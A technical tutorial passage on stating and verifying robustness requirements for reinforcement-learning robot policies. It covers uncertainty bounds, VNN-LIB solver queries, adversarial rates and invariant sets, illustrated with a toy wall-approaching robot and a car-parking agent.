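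**Acting.** *Actuator Reality Shaping for Zero-Shot Sim-to-Real Robot Learning* (2026) splits the error of a motor-driven joint into two parts. Wrong values for inertia and damping multiply the simulated response by a factor 1 + Δ, while friction and outside loads add a disturbance. With only the first kind of error, the wall robot never crosses the one-metre mark even if its moves are up to twice as long as commanded, because the policy commands only half the distance to the mark. But if the sensor and motors are perfect and a sloping floor rolls the robot an extra 5 cm towards the wall on every step, a robot starting from 5 m crosses the mark on the sixth step. It keeps rolling because the policy never moves it backward, and it breaks the half-metre requirement on step 16.

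**The body and its surroundings.** *Physical AI* (2026) lists mass distribution, joint friction, motor strength and ground friction among the quantities that differ between a humanoid robot and its simulated copy. *Embodiment-conditioned Generalist Control for Multirotor Aerial Robots* (2026) tested a flight policy that receives a description of the aircraft as part of its input. The policy performed well with moderate errors in the stated mass and motor response time, but worse with larger ones. Parameters also drift as batteries drain and tyres wear, so a bound measured on a new robot may not hold a year later.

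Starting conditions are easy to set too narrowly. Bacci's proofs for the pole on a cart assume that the pole starts within 0.05 radians (about 3°) of upright, although later stages of training could start it at up to 0.2 radians. The set S₀ also includes the scene in which the agent starts. In published results compared by Wibowo and colleagues, one agent trained on simulated highways kept its full score under mild changes of weather and light, but lost about 96 percent of it on roads with roundabouts, narrow lanes and tunnels.

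**Other agents and attackers.** A claim about other agents needs a limit on what they can do. If another car can cut in one metre ahead at half the controlled car's speed, no cruise-control policy is safe, and the engineer learns nothing from an analysis that allows it. A usable entry would give the hardest braking and closest cut-in the claim covers.

An attacker picks the most harmful values for terms already in the equations. The entry should limit the size of these changes and state what the attacker can see. *Robust Markov Decision Processes*, by Suilen, Badings and colleagues, gives an example with two actions, a and b, that each yield a reward of 50 or 100. An opponent sets a single number between 0.1 and 0.9, which is both the probability that a yields 50 and the probability that b yields 100. If the opponent sees the action before setting the number, it can hold the expected reward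 to 55 for either action. If it has to set the number without seeing the action, an agent that picks a or b by tossing a coin gets 75 on average.

**The policy itself.** Randomness in the policy is the only uncertainty listed here that needs no measurement, because the network computes the probabilities. An engineer can remove it by always taking the most probable action, but this creates a different policy that needs its own verification. The way the machine runs the policy can also change, for example when engineers round the weights to fit a smaller chip. Wibowo and colleagues found that none of the studies they compared had tested this kind of change.

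### What a missing delay costs

Delay is the time between a sensor measurement and the moment the resulting command takes effect. *Optimization, Optimal Control, and Reinforcement Learning for Robotics* (2026) explains that training often hides this delay because many simulators advance the physics only after the policy has returned an action. A real robot keeps moving while the network computes. It recommends measuring the delay on the robot, including how much it varies, and reproducing it in the simulator.

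Suppose the wall robot's sensor is perfect, but the policy always acts on the observation from one step earlier. The first step has no earlier observation, so the policy uses the starting distance.

| Step | Distance before the move (m) | Observation used (m) | Move (m) | Distance after the move (m) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5 | 5 | 2 | 3 |
| 2 | 3 | 5 | 2 | 1 |
| 3 | 1 | 3 | 1 | 0 |

The robot reaches the wall on the third step. In the earlier example, with readings 0.8 m too long, it took five steps to break the half-metre requirement and was still 0.35 m from the wall. Here, the delayed observation is 2 m longer than the true distance on the second and third steps. A proof covering every sensor error up to 0.8 m would therefore not cover this run, and calibrating the sensor would reveal no fault.

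Once delay is on the list, the analyst can easily model it by adding the previous distance to the state, so that the next state again depends only on the current one. The analyst can also use the model to repair the policy. If the robot moves a quarter of the excess distance instead of half, then with the same delay it moves to 4, 3, 2.25, 1.75 and 1.44 m and never crosses the one-metre mark.

### Randomness that stays and ignorance that shrinks

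Suppose the wall robot's wheels spin without moving it one time in ten. An engineer who knows this rate exactly still cannot predict whether the next move will fail. This randomness is called aleatoric uncertainty. Better tyres would reduce it, but more measurement would not. In practice, the engineer doesn't know the exact rate either. This ignorance is called epistemic uncertainty, and it shrinks as data accumulate.

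Hoeffding's inequality turns a test into a bound on the rate. If p is the true probability of a failed move and p̂ is the fraction of failures in n independent steps, then

P(|p̂ − p| ≥ t) ≤ 2·exp(−2nt²)

To have confidence 1 − δ, the engineer sets the right-hand side equal to δ and solves for t:

t = √(ln(2/δ) / 2n)

If the robot fails to advance in 100 of 1,000 steps and the engineer wants 99 percent confidence, then p̂ = 0.1, n = 1,000 and δ = 0.01, which gives t = √(5.298/2,000) ≈ 0.0515. Rounding outwards, the engineer can be 99 percent confident that the true rate lies between 0.048 and 0.152. The engineer can use these bounds directly in an interval Markov decision process, a model whose transition probabilities are known only to within such bounds.

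The margin shrinks with the square root of the number of steps, so a hundred times the data makes the interval ten times narrower. With 10,000 failures in 100,000 steps, the interval would be 0.095 to 0.105, but the robot would still fail to move about one time in ten.

If the engineer estimates several rates, the chances of error add up. Bounding each of ten rates with 99.9 percent confidence is enough to give 99 percent confidence that all ten lie within their bounds. The interval for this robot then widens to between 0.038 and 0.162. Hoeffding's inequality is also cautious, because it holds for any true rate. An exact calculation for counts of successes and failures would give an interval about half as wide here.

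Like the formula for clean runs, this one requires independent samples and applies only to the conditions tested. Slips on a patch of oil come in clusters, so a thousand steps there provide less information than a thousand independent samples would.

### A set, a distribution, or a set of distributions

Each entry on the list needs a mathematical form, and the form decides what kind of claim is possible.

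| Form | Example for the wall robot | What it assumes | When it suits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Set | The sensor error is between −0.8 and 0.8 m | The true value never leaves the set | Attackers, biases, hard safety limits |
| Probability distribution | Each move fails with probability 0.1, independently of the others | The frequencies are right and stay right | Well-measured noise, claims about failure rates |
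| Set of distributions | Each move fails with a probability between 0.049 and 0.151 | The true distribution is one of those in the set | Rates estimated from limited data |

A set of possible values doesn't show how likely each one is, so an analysis has to consider the most extreme value as fully as the most ordinary one. This is appropriate for an attacker, who will look for the extreme, but it can be very pessimistic for random noise because it allows the worst error on every step of a long run.

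Gaussian noise has no largest value, so any bounded set leaves some of it out. If an engineer cuts the distribution off at three standard deviations, about one reading in 370 falls outside the set. A sensor that takes 50 readings a second would produce such a reading about every seven seconds, and a proof over the set does not cover what happens then.

A distribution is the most informative way to describe an uncertainty and the easiest to get wrong, because the rare events in its tails matter most and the data contain few of them. It is also a poor model of attackers, who can change their behaviour once they know what the engineer assumed.

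A set of distributions is an option between these two. The analyst works out the result for the worst distribution in the set, which still treats outcomes as random but assumes the worst about which distribution is the true one. Suilen and colleagues describe several ways to specify such a set. The analyst can give an interval for each transition probability, as in the Hoeffding example, limit how far the whole distribution may be from an estimate, or give a finite list of possible environments, such as a dry, a wet and an icy floor.

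Sometimes the engineer also knows how likely each environment is. Suilen and colleagues use the example of a drone whose chances of drifting off course depend on the weather. Past weather records give a distribution over these conditions, so the engineer can ask how likely a safe flight is on a random day. Planning for the worst weather on record would instead address whether a flight is safe even in that weather, and might rule out flying altogether.

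Separate intervals can also allow combinations of values that cannot occur. If the wall robot's slip rate depends only on the floor, it is the same at every distance from the wall, but an analysis with one interval per state lets it be 0.049 at 5 m and 0.151 at 3 m. The resulting guarantee is valid but weaker than necessary. Keeping the rates linked would strengthen it. However, there are fast methods for separate intervals, while Suilen and colleagues report that with linked rates even evaluating a given policy is NP-hard in general, so no known method is fast on all large problems.

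If a bound is too narrow, the real system will go outside it and the guarantee will no longer apply, but a bound that is too wide may make the requirement impossible to prove, as happened to most of Bacci's cruise-control agents with 5 cm of sensor error. *Extending the Speed Limit of Quadrupedal Locomotion via Refined Actuator Modeling* (2026) notes that varying the simulator too much in training can also lower the best performance an agent reaches, especially in fast running, and proposes a more accurate motor model to address this. Recording next to each bound whether it came from a measurement, a data sheet or a guess is therefore useful, because a few days of measurement will help most with the guesses.

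### Fixed during a run, or new at every step

Two robot fleets can have the same slip rate but behave very differently. If ten robots each attempt 100 moves and 100 of the 1,000 moves fail, every robot's wheels could be slipping one time in ten, or nine robots could never slip while the tenth has a broken axle and never moves. The probability that a robot picked at random is still 5 m from the wall after six steps is one in a million in the first fleet and one in ten in the second.

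The broken axle also invalidates the Hoeffding calculation above. Each robot either always moves or never does, so the test contains ten independent observations, not a thousand. With n = 10, the 99 percent interval for the share of broken robots runs from 0 to about 0.61, which is too wide to be informative. Narrowing it requires testing more robots, because more steps with the same ten would add no information.

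Each entry should state whether the value stays the same throughout a run, like a robot's mass or a sensor's calibration error, or can change at every step, like wind speed. Treating a fixed value as changeable is safe but pessimistic, because the analysis then includes impossible runs in which the mass jumps between 9 and 11 kg. The opposite mistake is unsafe, because the analysis then leaves out runs that can happen.

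Suilen and colleagues cite a proof that both versions give the same worst-case return for the best memoryless policy, as long as the limits for each state and action are separate and the opponent also plays without memory. The results can differ when the agent sees the state only partially, as most robots do. An agent with memory may also be able to notice a fixed value and adapt to it. *Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning Through Adversarial Attacks and Training* (Schott, Delas and colleagues, 2024) cites work in which recurrent networks, which carry information from step to step, detect changed dynamics in this way.

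Bounds on intermittent disturbances need to cover how often they occur as well as how large they are. Gu and colleagues used a language model to choose harmful changes to the observations of a simulated four-legged robot. The robot's return fell further when the changes came every 100 steps than when they came every 500.

### Which sources hurt most

Knowing in advance which uncertainties need the tightest bounds would save work. Several groups have measured in simulation which sources are most damaging, and sensing usually ranks first, though there are some reasons for caution.

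*Benchmarking Deep Reinforcement Learning for Navigation in Denied Sensor Environments* (Wisniewski, Chatzithanos et al., 2024) tested agents that drove a simulated robot to a goal in a maze 10 m across. Some of the agents used a lidar, a laser sensor that measured the distance to obstacles in 20 directions. The researchers placed a square zone somewhere in the maze where the lidar readings had random errors of up to 5 m. Without a zone, lidar agents trained with the algorithms TD3 and PPO reached the goal in 87.2 and 83.0 percent of runs, respectively. With a zone of 7 by 7 m, the rates fell to 51.4 and 35.2 percent.

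Other agents steered by camera, and their image went black inside the zone. The best of them, DreamerV3, fell from 90.8 to 73.2 percent with a zone of 3 by 3 m. The researchers then removed the obstacles and put a zone of this size around the goal. A PPO agent that had reached the goal every time without the zone now reached it in 5 of 100 runs. The agent stopped as soon as the camera failed.

Training with small noise zones had mixed effects. The PPO lidar agent's success rate rose from 35.2 to 54.0 percent with the large zone, but fell from 83.0 to 68.0 percent without a zone. TD3 agents did worse in every condition. Training with noise also changed how the PPO agent failed. In one set of 100 runs with the large zone, the agent trained without noise reached the goal 26 times, crashed 24 times and ran out of time 50 times. The agent trained with noise reached the goal 49 times and crashed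 51 times. This happened because the reward penalized running out of time by a total of 1 point, the same as a crash, so the agent had little to lose by driving on through the noise. A safety engineer might well prefer the agent trained without noise, because it often stopped instead of crashing.

That benchmark varied only the sensing. Gu and colleagues trained a simulated two-legged runner with PPO, then added random noise to either its observations or its actions. Wibowo and colleagues converted those results to percentage losses to compare the two sources of uncertainty.

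| Noise in testing (standard deviation) | Return | Loss |
|---|---|---|
| None | 5,751 | – |
| Observations, 0.10 | 901 | 84% |
| Observations, 0.15 | 616 | 89% |
| Actions, 0.10 | 3,790 | 34% |
| Actions, 0.15 | 3,072 | 47% |

Observation noise did far more damage than action noise, but Wibowo and colleagues caution that equal standard deviations may not be equally strong disturbances. An observation mixes joint angles with speeds, and an action is a motor command, so a standard deviation of 0.10 may be a large error in one and a small error in the other. A fairer test would set each noise source to the level found on the real machine.

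*Towards Understanding the Impact of Plasticity Loss on Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes a 2022 pole-balancing experiment with similar results. Noise in the observations and in the physics hurt agents much more than noise in the actions. As with the TD3 agents in the maze, adding the disturbance to training did not solve the problem. Agents trained with observation noise did worse than agents trained without it at every noise level in testing.

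The ranking of uncertainties can also depend on the policy. Wibowo and colleagues compared two agents, PIE-G and SGQN, that controlled a simulated robot hand from camera images. With a large change in colours, PIE-G lost about 30 percent of its success rate and SGQN lost 64 percent. With a large change in camera position, PIE-G lost 81 percent and SGQN lost 43 percent. Both agents faced the same changes, so the ranking did not reverse because one agent faced stronger disturbances. Published rankings can suggest what to test first, but the engineer still has to vary each source of uncertainty on the policy that will run.

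## Stating a requirement on a single decision

Once the uncertainties are listed and bounded, the engineer can state what the policy must do despite them. The simplest requirement applies to a single decision and sets a condition that the network's output must meet for every observation in a given set. Checking it doesn't require a model of the environment, because the requirement doesn't depend on what happens after the output. Marzari and colleagues call the tools for this task the most mature in the field.

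The standard form has a network f, a set of inputs X and a set of outputs Y. If Y contains the unwanted outputs, the requirement fails exactly when

there is an x in X with f(x) in Y

A solver searches for such an x. If it finds one, it returns "satisfiable" and x as a counterexample. If it proves that none exists, it returns "unsatisfiable", which means the requirement holds for every input in X.

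### A query for the wall robot

Suppose the wall robot is 0.9 m from the wall and must move at most 0.1 m. If ε is 0.3 m, the reading can lie anywhere from 0.6 to 1.2 m, and the unwanted outputs are moves longer than 0.1 m. VNN-LIB, the standard text format for such queries, expresses this as follows, after a line with the version number:

```
(declare-network robot
  (declare-input X real [1])
  (declare-output Y real [1]))
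(assert (>= X[0] 0.6))
(assert (<= X[0] 1.2))
(assert (> Y[0] 0.1))
```

X[0] is the reading and Y[0] is the move. The solver searches for a reading that makes all three assertions true. The longest reading, 1.2 m, gives a move of 0.5 · (1.2 − 1) = 0.1 m, which does not exceed the limit, so the query is unsatisfiable. In general, the longest move from 0.9 m is 0.5 · (0.9 + ε − 1), which is at most 0.1 m exactly when ε is at most 0.3 m. With ε = 0.4 m, the solver could return a reading of 1.3 m, for which the robot moves 0.15 m.

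The last assertion is the opposite of the requirement. It is easy to forget this reversal, partly because papers differ on what Y means. Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026) explain in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* that a specification in this annual solver contest always describes a counterexample. But *Neural Network Verification is a Programming Language Challenge* (2025) uses the form "for all x, P(x) implies Q(f(x))", where Q is the desired behaviour.

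Even one paper can mix the two. Marzari and colleagues define Y as the unsafe outputs, but for a robot with an obstacle ahead they give the condition max(y₁, y₂) > y₀, where y₀ is the output for "forward" and the others are for turning. That condition holds when the robot turns, as it should, so under their definition a solver would report correct behavior as a violation.

Two quick checks catch most such errors. The engineer can run the query on a network that obviously breaks the requirement, and can delete the output condition to confirm that the solver finds an input. For example, both checks would catch swapped bounds on the reading, since no input satisfies both bounds and the answer is "unsatisfiable" for every network.

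The query also contains the word "real", which Roy, Antony and colleagues (2026) introduced in *VNN-LIB 2.0* because many solvers calculate with exact real numbers, while computers run networks with rounded ones. By writing "real", the engineer accepts this difference. In 32-bit arithmetic, a computer stores 1.2 as about 1.20000005, and the wall robot's move comes out at about 0.10000002 m. The requirement with ε = 0.3 m therefore holds in exact arithmetic but fails very slightly on the computer.

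The contest organisers changed their rules in 2026 to handle such cases. If a counterexample meets the output condition only to within 0.0001, the tool that found it still earns its points, but the organisers do not count the counterexample as evidence against a tool that reported a proof. An engineer can avoid the problem by proving a slightly stricter limit than the robot needs.

### Same action, bounded change, forbidden action

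**Same action.** For an agent with a finite list of actions, the engineer can require that the chosen action stays the same for every input within ε of a given state. Researchers call this local robustness. If the agent chooses action k at that state, the query asks whether any other output can reach y_k:

y_j ≥ y_k for some j ≠ k

Local robustness comes from image classification, where each picture has a correct label. *Certifiable Robustness to Adversarial State Uncertainty in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Everett, Lütjens and How, 2020) explains that it fits agents less well because an agent's state has no correct label, some wrong actions are much worse than others, and each action affects the states the agent encounters next. If a sensor error makes a robot pass an obstacle on the left instead of the right, the robot violates local robustness but does no harm. A robot that drives into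 the obstacle regardless of its sensor readings satisfies local robustness.

The requirement also cannot hold everywhere. Any agent that uses more than one action has to switch between them at some point in the input range, and states within ε of the switch fail the requirement however well the agent was trained. A claim that an agent is "robust in 95 percent of states" therefore depends heavily on which states the researchers picked.

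Everett and colleagues also note that a warning about a sensitive action does not give the agent an alternative. Their agent uses a network to estimate the return of each action. It computes a guaranteed lower bound on each estimate over all states within ε of the observation, then takes the action with the highest bound.

**Bounded change.** If the output is a quantity such as a speed, small changes are usually harmless. The engineer can require that the output changes by at most a stated amount κ:

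|f(x′) − f(x)| ≤ κ for every x′ within ε of x

The wall robot's move changes by at most half the change in the reading, so an error of 0.3 m alters the move by at most 0.15 m. This bound holds at every distance, so it is a global robustness property. Checking such a property over all pairs of inputs requires a query with two copies of the network. Roy and colleagues let the engineer declare that the copies are equal, so the solver can reuse results about one copy for the other. With the older version of VNN-LIB, people had to merge the copies into a new network, so the file they verified differed from the one that ran.

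Bounds on output change can support a larger safety argument. *Efficient Global Robustness Certification of Neural Networks via Interleaving Twin-Network Encoding* (2022) presents a cruise-control case study in which a network estimates the distance to the car ahead from a camera image. If each pixel changes by at most 2 of 255 brightness levels, the estimate provably changes by at most 0.0568. The paper uses this result to bound the total error in the distance at 0.1298, which is small enough to show that the controller is safe. With changes of up to 5 levels, the error sometimes exceeded what the safety argument allowed, although no unsafe state occurred in the paper's runs.

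**Forbidden action.** Here the engineer describes a situation and names an action that the policy must never take in it. For the robot with an obstacle ahead, the unwanted outputs are those where "forward" scores at least as high as both turns:

y₀ ≥ y₁ and y₀ ≥ y₂

The Turtlebot's collision requirements had this form. The inequalities are reversed for networks that take the action with the lowest output, such as a well-known set for aircraft collision avoidance. A forbidden-action requirement doesn't depend on what the policy does at some reference state, so checking it also detects a policy that is consistently wrong.

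In a simple enough environment, a list of forbidden actions can rule out every accident. In the grid game that Corsi and colleagues studied, four sensors detect obstacles in the neighbouring cells, and each move takes the agent exactly one cell. An agent that never steps towards a detected obstacle cannot collide. In their robot navigation task, the agent senses only part of its surroundings and chooses its speeds from a continuous range, so their list of requirements does not rule out every collision.

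Forbidden-action requirements are easy to write too strictly. With a perfect sensor, the wall robot meets the requirement "Within 1 m, never move." But at a true distance of 1 m, an imperfect sensor can read 1 + ε, and the robot then moves 0.5ε, so the requirement fails for every positive ε. Retraining would not help, because any policy that moves at every reading above 1 m fails the same way. It cannot distinguish a robot at 1 m with a long reading from one slightly farther away with an accurate reading. The engineer can instead allow a small move or apply the ban only closer to the wall.

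| Requirement on the wall robot | Largest ε for which it holds |
|---|---|
| At 0.7 m, move at most 0.1 m | 0.5 m |
| At 0.9 m, move at most 0.1 m | 0.3 m |
| Anywhere from 0.5 to 1 m, move at most 0.1 m | 0.2 m |
| Within 0.9 m, never move | 0.1 m |
| Within 1 m, never move | None above zero |

### Choosing ε for each sensor

The engineer can measure the sensor's error and ask for a proof at that ε, or find the largest ε for which the requirement holds and buy a sensor whose error stays within it. *Maximum Resilience of Artificial Neural Networks* (2017) describes the second approach as a contract between two teams, in which the network tolerates errors up to a bound and the sensor team guarantees that errors stay within that bound. For the wall robot, a sensor accurate to 0.2 m would be enough for the third row of the table.

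Most agents have several inputs, and one ε for all of them is often wrong. Lütjens, Everett and How (2019) point out in *Certified Adversarial Robustness for Deep Reinforcement Learning* that a single number makes sense for images because all pixels share a scale, but that a robot may observe positions, angles and joint torques. If distance is in metres and heading is in radians, ε = 0.3 means an error of 30 cm in one and 17° in the other. Scaling every input to run from 0 to 1 hides this problem without solving it. For a distance sensor with a 10 m range and a compass that covers 360°, an ε of 0.01 after scaling means 10 cm and 3.6°, regardless of how accurate the instruments are.

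Lütjens and colleagues therefore give each input i its own error limit εᵢ, which can be zero for a value the agent knows exactly. A distance measure, or norm, then determines which errors can occur together, based on the ratio of each error's size to its limit. With the ℓ∞ norm, the largest ratio must be at most 1, so every input can be at its limit at once. With the ℓ₁ norm, the ratios must sum to at most 1. The ℓ₂ norm lies in between and requires the squares of the ratios to sum to at most 1.

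The choice of norm matters more as the number of inputs grows. If nine inputs are all off by the same fraction of their limits, that fraction can reach 100 percent under ℓ∞, 33 percent under ℓ₂ and 11 percent under ℓ₁. For sensors with separate error limits on their data sheets, ℓ∞ is the natural choice, because the other two would exclude the case where every sensor drifts to its limit together, as on a hot day.

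None of these norms describes a raindrop that makes one laser reading jump to an arbitrary value. The engineer can state that case as "any one of the nine readings may take any value", which VNN-LIB can express by joining nine input ranges with "or". Camera movement also needs its own description, because a small shift changes many pixels at once. For one of the contest's benchmarks, researchers computed the range of each pixel as a camera moves or turns slightly, and used those ranges as the input set. The movements are tiny, for example a hundredth of a millimetre, so the proofs give little assurance about a camera that has come loose.

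### How much of the input range fails

A single counterexample shows that a requirement fails, but not whether the policy breaks it on almost all of the input set or only a small part of it. The Adversarial Rate, which Corsi and colleagues used in the experiments on apparently collision-free agents, measures this as the percentage of the input set, by volume, on which the policy breaks the requirement.

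In this example, the wall robot is again at 0.9 m, the limit on its move is 0.1 m, and ε = 0.4 m. The splitting method divides any range that contains both safe and unsafe readings.

| Readings (m) | Moves (m) | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 to 1.3 | 0 to 0.15 | Split |
| 0.5 to 0.9 | 0 | Safe |
| 0.9 to 1.3 | 0 to 0.15 | Split |
| 0.9 to 1.1 | 0 to 0.05 | Safe |
| 1.1 to 1.3 | 0.05 to 0.15 | Split |
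| 1.1 to 1.2 | 0.05 to 0.1 | Safe |
| 1.2 to 1.3 | 0.1 to 0.15 | Unsafe above 1.2 |

The unsafe readings span 0.1 m out of 0.8 m, so the rate is 12.5 percent. For larger networks, the method may have to split many times to reach a chosen precision.

The rate is a share of volume, which equals a probability only if all inputs in the set are equally likely. If the wall robot's sensor always reads 0.4 m too long, the robot breaks this requirement every time it is at 0.9 m. Volume is also misleading when each input consists of many values. The navigation agents that Corsi and colleagues tested take 17 values, and an unsafe region that spans half the range of each would fill less than 0.001 percent of the volume.

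It is also unclear how well the rate predicts the severity of failures. Among four navigation agents trained with the algorithm TD3, collisions in runs that started near each agent's unsafe inputs rose with the rate, from 12 percent of runs for the agent with a rate of 1.0 percent to 34 percent for the agent with a rate of 6.5 percent. Five agents trained with PPO showed no such pattern. The PPO agent with the lowest rate, 0.8 percent, collided slightly more often in these runs than one with a rate of 1.9 percent.

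#### Where it fails

The unsafe region, the set of all inputs in X that lead to unwanted outputs, is more informative than its size. For the wall robot, it is every reading above 1.2 m and up to 1.3 m. In the grid game, Corsi and colleagues computed a separate rate for each cell, which mapped where position noise could lead the agent into an obstacle.

The requirement can also refer to the region. An engineer who cannot eliminate the region might require that it contain no reading the sensor can produce in the building where the robot works. *Enumeration-Guided Training of Neural Hamilton-Jacobi Safety Certificates*, a 2026 paper on networks that mark states as safe or unsafe, approximates the whole region where the network breaks its conditions and trains on it, instead of correcting the single points that a gradient attack finds.

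Computing the region of unsafe inputs exactly is harder than finding one counterexample, so most methods approximate it. *On the Probabilistic Learnability of Compact Neural Network Preimage Bounds* (2025) reports that the exact region for one small network has 131 pieces and took well over an hour to compute, while an approximate method covered 90 percent of it in under a second. That coverage is enough to show a developer where to collect more training data, but a runtime monitor that blocks only the reported region would miss the other 10 percent. A monitor requires an outer approximation, which contains every unsafe input and probably some safe ones too.

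### A parking agent in three scenarios

*Robustness Verification of a Reinforcement Learning-based Agent for Automated Car Parking* (Bellotti, Berta and colleagues) applies forbidden-action requirements to an agent that parks an Audi in the driving simulator CARLA. The agent receives 61 laser distances and some signals from the car, each for the last five time steps, and sets the throttle, brake, steering and reverse gear. It parks successfully in 96 percent of attempts.

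The researchers took one moment from each of three successful runs and described two dangerous outputs for each moment. Negative steering values mean left, and all six descriptions also require the brake to be almost off. They used Marabou, the solver that found the Turtlebot violations.

| Scenario | Query | Unwanted output |
|---|---|---|
| Cars on both sides of the space | A1 | Forward, throttle at least 0.9, steering −0.75 or less |
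| | A2 | Forward, throttle at least 0.9, steering 0.75 or more |
| Car behind | B1 | Reverse, throttle 0.05 to 0.5 |
| | B2 | Reverse, throttle at least 0.75 |
| Two cars on the left | C1 | Forward, throttle at least 0.25, steering −0.75 or less |
| | C2 | Reverse, throttle at least 0.25, steering 0.75 or more |

Marabou returned "unsatisfiable" for all six queries. Each query fixed the inputs at the recorded values, so X contained a single input and the result is no stronger evidence than running the network once and reading its output. The descriptions also leave gaps. For example, a car that reverses towards the vehicle behind it with a throttle of 0.6 breaks neither B1 nor B2.

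Bellotti and colleagues then added random noise to the laser readings and repeated each test 1,000 times. They used Gaussian noise on all readings and "pixel noise", which replaces some readings entirely, as rain or a broken sensor element might. Gaussian noise had the worse effect. For A1, it produced the forbidden hard left acceleration in 11 percent of cases.

In nearly all the tests, violations became more common as the noise grew, then less common. For A1, they peaked at a Gaussian noise level of 0.6, where normal readings range from −1 to 1. At high noise levels the car often stood still, which counts as a pass in all six queries. Bellotti and colleagues suggest that large collision penalties in training taught the agent to move only when it was safe, and they point out that a stationary car can hand control back to the driver. This explanation may be right, but strong Gaussian noise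 also pushes the readings outside the range the agent saw in training, where standing still could be an accident of the network's weights. Either way, the six queries need to be paired with a liveness property requiring that the car eventually parks.

Each of the 1,000 repetitions checks one random input, so the noise results are tests rather than proofs. Bellotti and colleagues leave queries over ranges of inputs to future work. Such a query would let all 305 laser values, 61 for each of five time steps, vary by up to ε at once. An "unsatisfiable" result would cover every error up to that size, including some that cannot occur. For example, a miscalibrated laser shifts its five readings by the same amount, but the query would let each reading vary separately. Constraining the five errors to be equal would make the requirement easier to meet, but the proof would no longer cover noise that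 changes between readings.

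## Stating a requirement on a whole run

Each parking query covers a single moment, but whether the car hits anything depends on the whole manoeuvre. A requirement on a whole run applies to the closed loop of policy and environment, so the engineer has to model both.

### Every start, every error, every step

For an agent in a known environment without randomness, Marzari and colleagues define safety as follows: for every starting state in a given set and every time t ≥ 0, the state s_t is not unsafe. A robust version must also cover the uncertainties on the engineer's list. Let D, C and Θ be the allowed sensor errors, outside pushes and physical parameters. The requirement is then

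for every s₀ in S₀, every θ in Θ, every sequence d₀, d₁, … in D and every sequence c₀, c₁, … in C,

s_t is not in S_unsafe for any t ≥ 0

The parameters θ appear only once because they stay fixed during a run. Actuator errors and delays enter in the same way. A counterexample is a starting state, parameter values and a list of errors and pushes that together lead to an unsafe state. An engineer can replay it in the simulator.

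It helps to combine the policy and the physics into one function, which Li, Zhong and colleagues (2026), in *Bridging Control with Neural Network Verifier alpha-beta-CROWN*, call the closed-loop map. With sensor error δ, the wall robot's map is

g(x, δ) = x − 0.5·max(0, x + δ − 1)

A run applies g repeatedly, and δ can take any value between −ε and ε at each step. The requirement is that the distance never falls below 0.5 m.

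The engineer also has to choose how long a "never" requirement must hold. A finite horizon suits a task that ends, such as parking. Teuber, Mitsch and Platzer (2024), in *Provably Safe Neural Network Controllers via Differential Dynamic Logic*, object that time-bounded proofs typically cover seconds, but a cruise control must be safe however long the trip is. If the wall robot's sensor always reads 0.51 m too long, a robot that starts at 5 m is 0.49 + 4.51/2ᵗ metres from the wall after t steps. That is 0.508 m after eight steps and 0.499 m after nine, so a correct proof covering eight steps would miss the violation on the ninth.

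### A set the robot never leaves

An invariant set makes it possible to prove that a run stays safe forever without checking its infinitely many steps one by one. A set of states is invariant if every step from a state in the set ends in the set, under every allowed error and disturbance. If all runs start in an invariant set that contains no unsafe states, no run ever reaches one.

For the wall robot without delay, the distances of at least 1 − ε form such a set. The longest possible reading at distance x is x + ε, so the robot moves at most 0.5(x + ε − 1). The next distance x′ therefore satisfies

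x′ ≥ x − 0.5(x + ε − 1) = 0.5x + 0.5(1 − ε) ≥ 1 − ε

where the last step uses x ≥ 1 − ε. If ε is at most 0.5 m, then 1 − ε is at least 0.5 m and the robot meets its requirement forever. A robot that starts between 0.5 m and 1 − ε is safe too, because it always reads less than 1 m and stands still. The limit of 0.5 m is exact. If ε is larger, a sensor that always reads ε too long draws the robot ever closer to 1 − ε, which is now less than half a metre from the wall.

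Suppose the wheels also carry the robot 10 percent farther than the policy commands. Let e = x + ε − 1 be the robot's distance inside the edge of the set. The robot now moves at most 0.55e, so it stays at least 0.45e inside the set. The same argument works as long as the robot moves no more than twice the commanded distance, so the sensor can still be off by up to 0.5 m. The argument doesn't work for the sloping floor, because a robot at the edge rolls out of the set even when the policy commands no movement.

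An invariant set often has to leave out some states that are safe in themselves. Take the repaired policy for the delayed sensor, which moves a quarter of the excess over 1 m that it observed one step earlier. The condition "at least 1 m from the wall" is not invariant here. A robot that is at 1 m now and was at 3 m one step ago would move 0.5 m and cross the mark. Runs that start at rest never produce this combination, but the proof has to rule it out. Let eₜ now be the excess over 1 m at step t, and add the condition that it is at least half the previous excess. Then

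eₜ₊₁ = eₜ − 0.25eₜ₋₁ ≥ eₜ − 0.5eₜ = 0.5eₜ

so the condition also holds at the next step, and the excess never becomes negative. Checking this takes one line, but finding the extra condition takes some thought, and for a real robot it is usually the hard part.

For larger systems, a solver can do the checking. *Learning Neural Network Controllers with Certified Robust Performance via Adversarial Training* (2026) describes the set by a function V, as all states with V(x) ≤ ρ. In simplified form, its condition for a next state F(x, d) under a disturbance d of size at most d̄ is

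V(x) ≤ ρ and |d| ≤ d̄ together imply V(F(x, d)) ≤ ρ

For the wall robot, V(x) = −x and ρ = ε − 1 give the set used above. Li and colleagues point out that many control requirements similarly reduce to the sign of one expression over a range of states. Solvers that check single decisions can then also check these requirements, provided the expression includes the physics.

### Neither level implies the other

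With a sensor error of up to 0.3 m, the wall robot breaks the rule "Within 1 m, never move". But the proof above shows that a robot that starts at 5 m never comes closer than 0.7 m to the wall, so an engineer who rejected the policy for breaking the rule would be rejecting a safe robot.

The opposite case is more dangerous. If the sensor is accurate but one step late, the policy chooses the right move for every distance it receives, and the robot still hits the wall on the third step. A query about the network alone cannot detect this failure, because the fault is in the sensor's timing.

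Single-decision checks can still support a proof about whole runs if the engineer derives them from an invariant set. Teuber and colleagues start with a control envelope, a rule that lists the permitted actions in each state. They prove, or take from the control literature, that any controller obeying the envelope keeps the system in an invariant set that contains no unsafe states. A solver then checks that the network obeys the envelope in every state of that set. The proof about the physics covers unlimited time, and the solver only needs to examine the network.

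For the wall robot, a suitable envelope is "at distance x, move at most x − 0.5 metres". Any policy that satisfies it at every distance of 0.5 m or more, for every allowed reading, is safe forever, even if the policy is a large trained network. The three-number policy satisfies it exactly when ε is at most 0.5 m, which agrees with the direct proof. With the delayed sensor, the policy violates the envelope. At 1 m from the wall, the sensor still reads 3 m, so the robot moves 1 m when the envelope allows only 0.5 m. The check exposes the delay because the envelope refers to the true distance.

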